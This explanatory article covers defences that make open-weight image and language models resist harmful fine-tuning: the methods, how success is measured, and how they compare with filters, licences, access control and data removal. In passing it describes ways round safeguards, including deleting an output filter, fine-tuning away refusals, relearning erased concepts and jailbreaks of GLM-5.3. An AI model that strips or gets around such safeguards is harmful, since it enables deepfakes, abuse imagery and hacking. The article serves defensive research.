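# Immunizing open-weight models against harmful fine-tuning: aims, single-concept defences and their limits

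## What can someone do to a model once its weights are public?

Model immunization changes an AI model before its release so that retraining it for a harmful purpose is slow or fails, while ordinary use and harmless retraining still work. It applies to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who downloads such a model can do nearly everything to it that its developer could. The usual test case is Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators from Stability AI. Researchers designed the best-known methods against one harmful target at a time, such as a single painter's style, and it is far less clear how well those methods protect against several targets.

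### Weights, gradients and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. What the network can do depends on their values. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

Training finds good values. It needs a loss, which is a formula that gives a high number when the network's output on some examples is far from the target and a low number when it is close. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises or falls when that weight increases slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

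$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step length. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss is $(w-3)^2$. At $w=0$ the gradient is −6, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to 0.6, and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. Repeating the step brings $w$ ever closer to 3.

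Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts with the weights of a model that someone has already trained, usually at great cost, and continues on a small set of new examples. In the toy case, a model that starts at $w=2.5$ has a loss of only 0.25 and needs few steps to finish. People fine-tune because of this head start, and harmful fine-tuning uses it to add or restore a capability that the developer wanted to withhold.

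Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new task produces a complete new copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route called low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, that means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. When Hu and colleagues applied the method to some of GPT-3's matrices at rank 4, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

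### How an image generator learns

The design behind Stable Diffusion comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Training takes a picture with its caption, mixes in random noise, and adjusts the network until it can predict which noise went in. To generate a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step, with the user's prompt steering each prediction. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, one of the first immunization methods for image models, write the loss as follows:

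$$L(x, c; \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w_t \left\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \right\|_2^2 \,\right]$$

- $x$ is the training picture, and $c$ is its text prompt in numerical form.
- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network.
- $\epsilon$ is the random noise that training adds.
- $t$ is a randomly drawn time step, which fixes how much noise goes in, and $x_t$ is the picture with that much noise.
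- $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ is the network's prediction of the noise.
- $w_t$ lets some noise levels count for more than others.
- $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth, and $\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}$ is the average over random draws of $t$ and $\epsilon$.

Stable Diffusion applies this loss to a compressed version of the image, which saves a lot of computation. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which match features of the text against features of the half-finished image.

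The loss formula is the same whatever the picture shows. Someone with pictures of a particular woman can use the loss that trained the model to draw churches to train it to draw her face, without any special tools.

### Teaching a model something new

Researchers call the target of fine-tuning a concept, which can be a style, an object, a person or a kind of content. A set of example pictures and a text prompt represent the concept. Personalization means teaching an image model a new, specific subject from a few photographs. Personalization methods differ mainly in which numbers in the model they change.

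*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the most, because it fine-tunes all layers of the network. It uses three to five photographs of one subject, with a caption that joins a rare, meaningless word to an ordinary noun such as "dog". A second term in the loss trains the model on pictures of ordinary dogs that it generated before fine-tuning, so that it does not start drawing every dog as this one. Training Stable Diffusion this way took about five minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

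Textual Inversion (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022, *An Image is Worth One Word*) keeps every weight frozen and uses the same noise-prediction loss to find one new "word", a vector of numbers that makes the model reproduce three to five example pictures when it appears in a prompt. Ruiz and colleagues point out that, because only the input changes, the method is limited by what the frozen network can express. This is not strictly fine-tuning, but immunization researchers count it among the adaptation methods that a defence should resist.

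Custom Diffusion teaches a text-to-image model new concepts by training only a small part of it. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, first fine-tuned a whole network and measured how much each kind of layer changed. The cross-attention layers changed most, although they hold only about 5% of the parameters. The method therefore trains only the two cross-attention matrices that receive the text (3% of the model's weights), together with a new word. It needs as few as four pictures and takes about six minutes on two processors. It can also learn several concepts at once or merge separately fine-tuned models.

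### Taking a concept out, and getting it back

Developers have also used fine-tuning to remove concepts from models. Retraining on cleaner data is an alternative, but it is slow and not very thorough. Stability AI used 150,000 processor-hours to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran an older version and the new one on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the older model and 417 from the new one.

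Their own answer was concept erasure, which edits a finished model so that it no longer produces a concept when prompted. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs only the name of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the name contributes. ESD then fine-tunes the model to predict the opposite:

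$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right)$$

The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the edit steers the model away from the concept. After 1,000 gradient steps, a prompt for a picture in the erased artist's style produces one in another style. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

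That claim is fair against a user who only deletes a safety filter, because an erased model has no separate filter to delete, but it does not hold against a user who trains the model. Zheng and Yeh used LoRA to fine-tune models from which ESD had erased a style or object. They trained on 20 pictures of the missing concept, and it came back within a few passes over them. Recovering an erased concept through fine-tuning is called relearning. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found the same weakness in a second erasure method and concluded that erasure suppresses a concept for certain prompts without removing the model's ability to draw it.

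More recent work suggests that users may undo an erasure without meaning to. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, report that fine-tuning an erased model for unrelated purposes with DreamBooth, LoRA or Custom Diffusion can weaken or reverse the erasure. They trace part of the effect to particular components of the attention layers, whose outputs drift back towards those of the original model during the new training. They also propose an erasure method that avoids changing those components. Erasure alone therefore gives little assurance that a concept will stay removed after the model is released.

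### What people do with released weights

People routinely modify open-weight models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing them, and traced family trees from base models to their fine-tuned descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21% of downloads on the site were of models fine-tuned on labelled examples, and 7% were of models that had been through two or more rounds of modification. Most of this modification is presumably harmless, and a defence that stopped all of it would remove much of the reason for publishing weights.

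Harmful variants of open-weight models are numerous. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site popular with makers of image models, for variants built to depict identifiable people. They found almost 35,000, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% targeted women. Many had labels or descriptions that pointed to sexual use, which the sites' rules and the law in some places try to prevent. Most were LoRA corrections, which a person can make from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a high-end home computer. These figures are a lower bound because they leave out variants traded privately.

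According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Zheng and Yeh also cite the copying of artists' work without consent and the duplication of celebrities' faces. Imitating a living painter's style is a different kind of wrong from making a sexual image of a child, but both involve fine-tuning a model in the same way on different pictures.

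Attacks on language models usually target their training to refuse dangerous requests, which fine-tuning on a set of harmful questions and answers can undo. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case, from before today's chatbots, in which someone fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from 4chan, a forum known for hate speech, and used it to post there. The practice has since grown into a supply chain of modified models, repackaged copies and applications. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour by fine-tuning or otherwise editing the weights. The number of distinct models is probably lower, because the report counted repositories and relied on a language model to classify them.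 Other users had repackaged these models into 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Among 1,643 applications built on such models, 10a Labs classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

### Why the developer cannot take it back

The repackaged copies matter as much as the originals, because deleting an original leaves them in other people's accounts, in several file formats and on more than one site. After 10a Labs had collected its data, an account with 936 of the compressed versions disappeared from Hugging Face, but these were only about 11% of the total. Weights can also spread without the developer choosing to publish them. Meta at first gave its language model, Llama, only to people who applied for access, but the weights soon leaked onto a file-sharing network.

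Henderson and colleagues describe an attacker who searches through a set of adaptation procedures and keeps whichever works best on the harmful task. The set includes plain fine-tuning, trials of different learning rates and other settings, and more advanced methods. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who has a harmful dataset and a limited number of training steps, minimizes the loss on that dataset, and can stop at whichever step gives the most useful model. The attacker can also change the network's architecture or the loss itself, because they have the weights. Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. Otherwise no change to the released weights could help, since the attacker would not need them.

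Failed attempts use up only the attacker's time and computing power, and the developer never learns of them. A single success may be enough for everyone else too, because the attacker can upload the harmful model for others to download and use without any fine-tuning.

In the gradient step above, the attacker picks the data, the loss $L$, the learning rate $\alpha$ and the number of steps, so the developer controls only the starting value of $\theta$.

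## What does immunization aim for, and how is success measured?

No starting value of $\theta$ can make harmful fine-tuning impossible, because an attacker can always replace the released weights with random numbers and train the network from scratch. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights. They therefore aim to make harmful fine-tuning take as many training steps as possible.

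How much harder immunization must make harmful fine-tuning depends on who has the weights. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", in which nobody is attacking and the extra training steps guard against accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. A delay of a few thousand steps might be enough to prevent accidental misuse but only a minor nuisance to a motivated attacker.

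### When starting from scratch is just as good

Henderson and colleagues were the first to define this aim precisely, and they called it task blocking. Adapting the model to a harmful task should take so much effort that an attacker "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model", but the model should stay useful for other tasks. Blocking succeeds if the released model gives the attacker no advantage over a randomly initialized network, which has the same design but no training.

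The advantage can take two forms, and each has its own measure. When examples of the harmful task are scarce, a pretrained model helps because it learns more from the few there are. The data-cost measure fixes the number of examples and compares the results:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

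- $\theta$ stands for the released weights and $\theta^r$ for random ones.
- $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task.
- $f$ is one way of fine-tuning, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of ways that the attacker can afford to try.
- $\mathcal{M}$ scores the resulting model on the harmful task, and higher is better for the attacker.

Suppose an attacker has 100 examples. The best run from the released weights gets 85% of test cases right, and the best run from random weights gets 60%. The released weights then give the attacker an advantage of 25 percentage points, which a successful block would reduce to zero or below. Henderson and colleagues average this advantage over datasets of different sizes. Both terms use the best run in $\mathcal{F}$, so a defence that defeats only the default settings gets no credit.

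With plenty of cheap data, even a random network may learn the task in the end. A pretrained model then mainly saves computing power, so the second measure fixes a level of performance $p$ and compares the cost of reaching it:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\,p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^r, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation needed to find a model that performs at level $p$, measured in training steps, hours or arithmetic operations. If random weights need 10,000 steps and the released weights need 500, the release saves the attacker 9,500 steps, while a perfectly blocked model would save none. Henderson and colleagues defined this measure but tested only the first measure.

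Neither measure is informative if the harmful task is too easy. Henderson and colleagues chose identifying a person's gender from a short professional biography as their harmful task. A random network passed 90% accuracy after ten examples, so a pretrained model had almost no advantage over it for immunization to remove. The researchers therefore made the task harder by replacing all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

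The standard is very strict for image generators. A randomly initialized network trained on only 20 of a painter's pictures would have little chance of producing a convincing new one. A fully immunized model would have to be just as poor a starting point for learning that painter's style, while still being able to generate everything else.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

Task blocking involves comparing the attacker's options, while *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets four conditions that the model itself must meet. These conditions were written for language models but apply equally well to image models.

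**Resistance.** The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, $h$, and the highest value they will accept, $\phi$. Strong resistance means that the immunized model $M^*$ stays within the limit however long the attacker trains:

$$h\big(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}\big) \le \phi \quad \text{for every number of steps } t$$

Weak resistance requires only that the model take a long time to cross the limit, ideally longer than the attacker can keep training. If the original model crosses it after 50 steps and the immunized one after 5,000, the attack takes a hundred times longer. Current methods are designed to provide weak resistance at best.

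The defender can set $\phi$ strictly, at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack, or more loosely, requiring only that the immunized model end up less harmful than an ordinary model after the same attack. The 2024 paper accepts the looser test as an early research goal for difficult datasets but does not count passing it as a real defence.

**Stability.** Before any fine-tuning, the immunized model should do harmless tasks about as well as the original. Without this condition, a developer could solve the problem trivially by releasing random weights. This useless model would score a perfect zero on both of Henderson and colleagues' measures, because it gives an attacker no advantage over starting from random weights. The paper adds that immunization should not make a model less safe in other ways, for instance by making it easier to trick with a clever prompt.

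The protection has to **generalize** to harmful examples that were not used in immunization, because the defender will not have the attacker's data. A model that resists fine-tuning only on 20 particular Van Gogh paintings would pass any test that reused those paintings, but an attacker could defeat the protection by using different ones. The paper calls protection against new examples of the same kind of harm in-domain generalization. Cross-domain generalization is protection against a different kind of harm, and it is harder to achieve. For example, the defender might immunize a model using toxic text, and the attacker might then fine-tune it to answer dangerous questions.

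Cross-domain generalization differs from protection in the multi-concept setting, where one set of weights must resist every concept on a list and the defender has examples of each. A model could resist all of them and still offer no protection against a concept the defender left out.

**Trainability** requires that harmless fine-tuning reach the same performance in roughly the same number of steps as before immunization. A model that no gradient step could improve would meet the other three conditions but fail this one. The paper treats trainability as optional, since such a model would still keep attackers out, but recommends it because if people cannot fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, many will want to undo the defence, and attackers could use their methods too.

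Two later definitions express much the same idea in three parts. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies linear probing, a simple attack in which the attacker leaves the network unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs. It measures the difficulty of a task by its condition number, which indicates how slowly gradient descent may converge. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition that does not depend on the type of model or attack.

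| Condition | What it requires | Zheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Harmful fine-tuning fails or takes too long | The harmful task becomes much harder | Harmful inadaptability |
| Stability | The released model works as well as the original | Performance on the original task stays about the same | Primary utility |
| Generalization | Protection holds for data the defender never had | No counterpart | Part of harmful inadaptability |
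| Trainability | Harmless fine-tuning works as before | The other task becomes no harder | Benign adaptability |

Zheng and colleagues define "harder" as harder than training the same classifier directly on the raw data, without the network. This resembles Henderson and colleagues' comparison with starting from scratch, because the raw data is what an attacker would have if the developer had released nothing. Zheng and colleagues' definition does not cover generalization, because it assumes the attacker uses the single harmful dataset it names. Li and colleagues let the attacker choose both the data and any feasible way of fine-tuning, which makes their definition of resistance much harder to satisfy. Both definitions require trainability.

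An experiment by Zheng and colleagues on house-price data shows why immunization should be measured on harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. They treated predicting the sale price as the harmful task and predicting the plot size as the harmless one. A method designed only to make the harmful task harder raised that task's condition number 90-fold, but it also raised the harmless task's 72-fold. Their full method raised the harmful task's condition number only 19-fold and cut the harmless task's to about a twentieth of its original value. They summarize such results in a relative immunization ratio, which is the factor by which the harmful task's condition number changes divided by the same factor for the harmless task. The ratio was 1.2 for the one-sided method and 356 for the full method, although the one-sided method did more to obstruct the harmful task.

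Zheng and Yeh found a similar problem with images. As a check on their method, they tried raising the model's loss on pictures of a wooden pot without simulating an attacker's fine-tuning. When they used DreamBooth to teach the model to draw an unrelated purse, the pictures came out badly.

### Scoring pictures

Researchers judge an image model's resistance by how closely the attacker's pictures resemble the target, and they have three standard automatic measures of this: CLIP, DINO and LPIPS. CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, and DINO is one that learned from pictures alone. Each turns a picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LPIPS measures the distance between two pictures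 by comparing how they activate the layers of a vision network, and its designers tuned it to match human judgements. Immunization papers report one minus LPIPS so that higher means more alike on all three scores.

Zheng and Yeh built their main metric, the similarity gap ratio (SGR), on these scores. They fine-tune two models on the harmful concept in the same way, one with immunization and one without, and compare the pictures that each produces with reference pictures of the concept:

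$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\mathcal{M}(x_r, x_A) - \mathcal{M}(x_r, x_I)}{\mathcal{M}(x_r, x_A)}$$

- $x_r$ stands for the reference pictures.
- $x_A$ stands for the pictures from the fine-tuned model without immunization.
- $x_I$ stands for the pictures from the fine-tuned model with immunization.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is one of the three similarity scores.

If the similarity is 0.80 without immunization and 0.60 with it, the SGR is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. An SGR of zero means that immunization made no difference. If the similarity with immunization is 0.84, the SGR is −5%, which means that immunization helped the attacker. In practice, when Zheng and Yeh used DreamBooth to teach an immunized model a particular chair, the SGR was −8.6% by CLIP and −14.7% by DINO.

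The SGR depends heavily on which similarity score is used. In Zheng and Yeh's test with Van Gogh's style, it was 4.8% by CLIP, 18.4% by DINO and 17.6% by LPIPS for the same model and attack. CLIP tends to give the smallest figures, probably because it gives fairly high scores even to quite different pictures, so the score cannot fall as far. An SGR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which similarity score was used.

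Like Henderson and colleagues' data measure, SGR fixes the attacker's effort and compares the results, but its baseline is the un-immunized model instead of a random one. A positive SGR shows that the immunized model is less harmful than an ordinary model after the same attack. Passing this looser test does not count as a defence under the 2024 conditions. SGR also measures only one point in the attack, so a model with a high SGR after 400 steps may have no protection after 4,000.

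The formula works with any measure of success at the harmful task, so it also applies outside image generation. Li and colleagues write it as $(U_{\text{prim}} - U_{\text{immu}})/U_{\text{prim}}$, where $U_{\text{prim}}$ and $U_{\text{immu}}$ are the harmful performance an attacker reaches starting from the original model and the immunized one. For an image classifier, $U$ is accuracy. If the attacker reaches 50% accuracy from the original model and 40% from the immunized one, the SGR is 20%.

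### Several concepts, and everything else

With several harmful concepts there are several SGRs. Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, average them into a mean similarity gap ratio:

$$\text{MSGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{SGR}_n$$

Suppose a developer wants to protect three painters. One defence gives SGRs of 30%, 30% and 0%, and another gives 20% for each. Both have an MSGR of 20%, but the first leaves the third painter unprotected. In the multi-concept setting, a model must resist every concept, so the lowest SGR matters at least as much as the average.

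Random weights would do very well on SGR and MSGR, because pictures of noise resemble no painter's work. Zheng and Yeh therefore added a check on trainability in their first paper, the relative similarity gap ratio (RSGR). It uses no reference pictures. For each concept, they fine-tune the original and the immunized model and measure how similar the two sets of pictures are to each other. A high similarity means that immunization changed little for that concept. This is what a developer wants for harmless concepts and does not want for the harmful one. With $S_o$ for the similarity on other concepts and $S_t$ for the similarity on the target:

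$$\text{RSGR} = \frac{S_o - S_t}{S_o}$$

If $S_o$ is 0.90 and $S_t$ is 0.60, the RSGR is 33%. If immunization disturbs everything equally and both scores are 0.60, the RSGR is zero, so random weights should no longer score well. In Zheng and Yeh's tests on ten objects, with CLIP as the score, the average RSGR was 13.8% when the attacker used Textual Inversion and 9.2% with DreamBooth, and every individual value was positive.

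RSGR measures how selective the damage is but not how large it is. With $S_o$ at 0.60 and $S_t$ at 0.30, RSGR rises to 50%, better than in the first example, although the harmless concepts are more damaged. The multi-concept version (MRSGR) averages the similarities over all the target concepts and over all the other concepts, then applies the same formula, so it doesn't measure the size of the damage either.

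Stability needs a separate test, because all these ratios are measured on models that have already been fine-tuned. After erasing one of ten objects from each model, Zheng and Yeh used an image classifier to check how well it still drew the other nine. The classifier recognized the right object in 70.6% of the pictures before immunization and in 49.3% afterwards, a drop they acknowledge as a limitation of their method. Someone who downloaded such a model just to make pictures would notice the difference.

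### Scoring text

Language-model researchers measure the same things with different tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) assesses its defence by how well it withstands harmful fine-tuning (resistance), how much general ability the model keeps (stability), and how well the model still learns harmless tasks (trainability).

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks that modify language models, has a stricter rule for what counts as a successful attack. It scores a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far they comply and how specific and convincing they are. For each attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that produces the most harmful model. This implements the search over $\mathcal{F}$ in Henderson and colleagues' formula. The attacked model must also keep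 at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model that scored 40% before the attack must score at least 36% after it.

Hossain and colleagues set this limit because heavy fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to everything but is no longer capable of much. The scoring system rates its answers as harmful, but they might be of little use to a criminal. The limit applies to the attacker's fine-tuned model, whereas stability concerns the model that the developer releases. A defence could do well under this limit by ensuring that the attacker can succeed only by wrecking the model, and SGR cannot detect this.

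Defences remain difficult to compare across papers. Hossain and colleagues checked four well-known language-model defences against three common measures of harmfulness and three of general ability, and no two of the papers that introduced those defences had used the same measure.

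## How does immunization differ from safety fine-tuning, filters and access control?

Developers already limit the misuse of their models in other ways, most of them older and far more common than immunization. In a 2023 review of these safeguards, Henderson and colleagues separated structural methods, such as licences and restricted access, from technical ones, such as filters and safety training. Once an attacker has the weights, the most important difference between safeguards is whether they are part of those weights, because a copy of the weights does not include filters, contracts or monitoring staff.

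| Safeguard | How it works | What is left once an attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | A separate program checks what the model produces | Nothing, once the attacker deletes it |
| Licence | Users agree not to do certain things | A legal claim, if the developer can find the attacker |
| Export control | A government restricts sales of chips or software abroad | Little, because fine-tuning needs few chips |
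| API-only access | The model runs only on the developer's computers | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning service | The developer runs the training for the customer | Nothing |
| Safety fine-tuning | Extra training makes the model refuse harmful requests | Refusals, until the attacker trains them away |
| Concept erasure | An edit stops the model from drawing a concept | The edit, until the model relearns the concept |
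| Data removal | The developer leaves harmful material out of training | A gap in what the model knows, until the attacker fills it |
| Immunization | The developer picks weights that are hard to fine-tune for harm | Some resistance to fine-tuning |

### Safeguards outside the weights

Stable Diffusion comes with an output filter that replaces any picture it classifies as offensive with a blank image. The filter works fairly well on a website that the developer runs, because users cannot remove it. Someone who has downloaded the model can remove it by deleting a few lines of code, and Henderson and colleagues cite a Reddit tutorial on doing this "in 5 seconds". Researchers have also bypassed the filter without changing the code.

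Licences rely on users keeping their word. Zheng and Yeh quote one that forbids using a model for "the purpose of harming others". OpenRAIL, a family of licences written for AI models, rules out uses such as defamation, disinformation and medical advice. These terms still apply to an attacker who has the weights, but the developer has to find out who broke them, sue in a country whose courts will enforce them, and pay for the case. The threat of a lawsuit probably restrains companies with a reputation to lose, but it does little to stop someone who makes sexual images of a classmate under a pseudonym. Some developers don't restrict use in this way. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence for GLM-5.3, a large language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, expressly allows fine-tuning, and the only condition it adds to a standard permissive licence concerns businesses that host the model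 for others.

Export controls on advanced chips can stop an attacker from training a large model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one takes far less computing power. Henderson and colleagues point to a project that ran a version of Llama with billions of weights on a MacBook Pro. Controls on software have usually been narrow. A 2020 US rule covered only programs that recognize objects in geospatial images and have four specific features, and someone later showed how to adapt CLIP to satellite pictures using freely available software. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Controls on general-purpose models would be harder to enforce, because people could copy the files as easily as they pirate software.

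Access control keeps most people from getting the weights. Meta let people download Llama and an earlier language model, OPT-175B, only after it had vetted them and they had signed an agreement. This costs the developer little, because it checks each applicant once and does not have to run the model for them. However, a single leak can make the weights available to people who were never vetted, as happened with Llama.

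A stricter version keeps the weights on the developer's computers. Customers can use the model only through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI and Anthropic work this way. The developer can watch for misuse, improve its filters and cut off a customer at any time. But hosting and monitoring are expensive, and a university research group may not be able to afford either.

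Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API, where the customer uploads examples and the developer runs the training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls this the black-box setting and calls open weights the white-box setting. The API customer chooses the data and at most a few settings, whereas an attacker with the weights controls the whole procedure. The developer can inspect the examples, refuse the job, or test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. An attacker might get past these checks with examples that look harmless individually, but the developer can still withdraw the resulting model. If the weights leak, the attacker can fine-tune them without any monitoring.

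### Safeguards inside the weights

Safety fine-tuning trains a model to behave well, for example by refusing dangerous requests. In a common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This training changes the weights, so every copy of the model includes the protection against people who simply ask for something harmful. Cleverly worded prompts can get around this protection, and further fine-tuning can remove it.

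Safety fine-tuning and immunization both change the weights before release. Safety fine-tuning lowers the harmfulness of the model as released, $h(M_{\theta[0]})$ in the notation used for resistance. Immunization is meant to keep $h(M^*_{\theta[t]})$ low after an attacker has taken $t$ training steps.

A model with a single weight shows why safety fine-tuning can make a model less harmful without making it hard to fine-tune back. Suppose the model is most harmful at $w=3$, so the attacker's loss is $(w-3)^2$, and safety fine-tuning has moved the weight to 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so ten steps take the weight almost nine-tenths of the way back. If safety fine-tuning had moved the weight twice as far away, the attacker would need only about three more steps to get equally close to 3, because the steps get longer as the distance grows.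 Immunization has to make each step less effective. In a real network, that means adjusting other weights that affect how strongly the loss responds to a given weight change.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* concludes that a model is "fundamentally unsafe" if fine-tuning can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaved beforehand. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, resisted manipulative prompts. It similarly warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

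Attackers do not always need to fine-tune. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Immunization would add little to models like these, because it protects safe behaviour that a model must already have.

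Concept erasure in image models has much the same strengths and weaknesses as safety fine-tuning in language models. Every copy of the model has the edit, but the model can relearn the erased concept.

### Leaving harmful material out of training

Data removal tries to stop the model from learning the harmful skill at all, whereas safety fine-tuning leaves the skill in place and trains the model not to use it. When removal works, even a clever prompt can't elicit the skill. But removal is rarely complete. Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, could still produce nudity after Stability AI filtered its training data.

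The Chinese developer Moonshot tried data removal on a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model with about three trillion weights. It announced the model in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from both the training text and the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version trained with the hacking material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

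The model's failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it is still very capable at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The new model gained almost 48 percentage points over K3 and would have gained 57 without the data removal, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

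One likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Someone who can find a flaw in order to fix it has most of the skill needed to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at code. Another possible reason is that Moonshot continued training a finished model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3". If the cuts applied only to the new training, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

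Moonshot's stated goal was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the data removal, Moonshot's model would have beaten that score, but the released version falls short of it. On that comparison, data removal was enough to meet the goal, although an attacker who chose Moonshot's model over DeepSeek's would lose less than five percentage points.

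Both of Moonshot's scores are for models that nobody else has fine-tuned. An attacker with a collection of hacking examples could train on them, starting from 81% rather than zero. Data removal makes this harder because the attacker has to supply the missing examples. These might be hard to find for rare technical knowledge, but are easy to find for a painter whose work is all over the internet. Immunization is supposed to make training on such examples less effective, so that it helps even when the attacker already has them.

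### Protecting the pictures instead of the model

Artists can also defend themselves without developers' help, using a method researchers call data poisoning. Before publishing a picture, an artist can use the Glaze or MIST tool to make changes to it that are too small for people to notice. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures then learns the wrong style or content.

Because the protection is in the pictures, it does not matter who has the weights or whether the developer cooperates. But it protects only the pictures that the painter alters. Copies already online stay usable, as do other people's photographs of her work, and an attacker may need only 20 pictures. Someone worried about deepfakes would have the same problem, since friends, employers and newspapers also publish photographs of them.

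Zheng and Yeh mainly object that data poisoning puts the burden on the people who need protection. Every artist has to know about the tool and use it on every picture before publishing. With immunization, whoever releases the model does the work once, and an artist doesn't have to do anything if the developer has included her style among the protected concepts. Immunization also covers old pictures that nobody can now alter.

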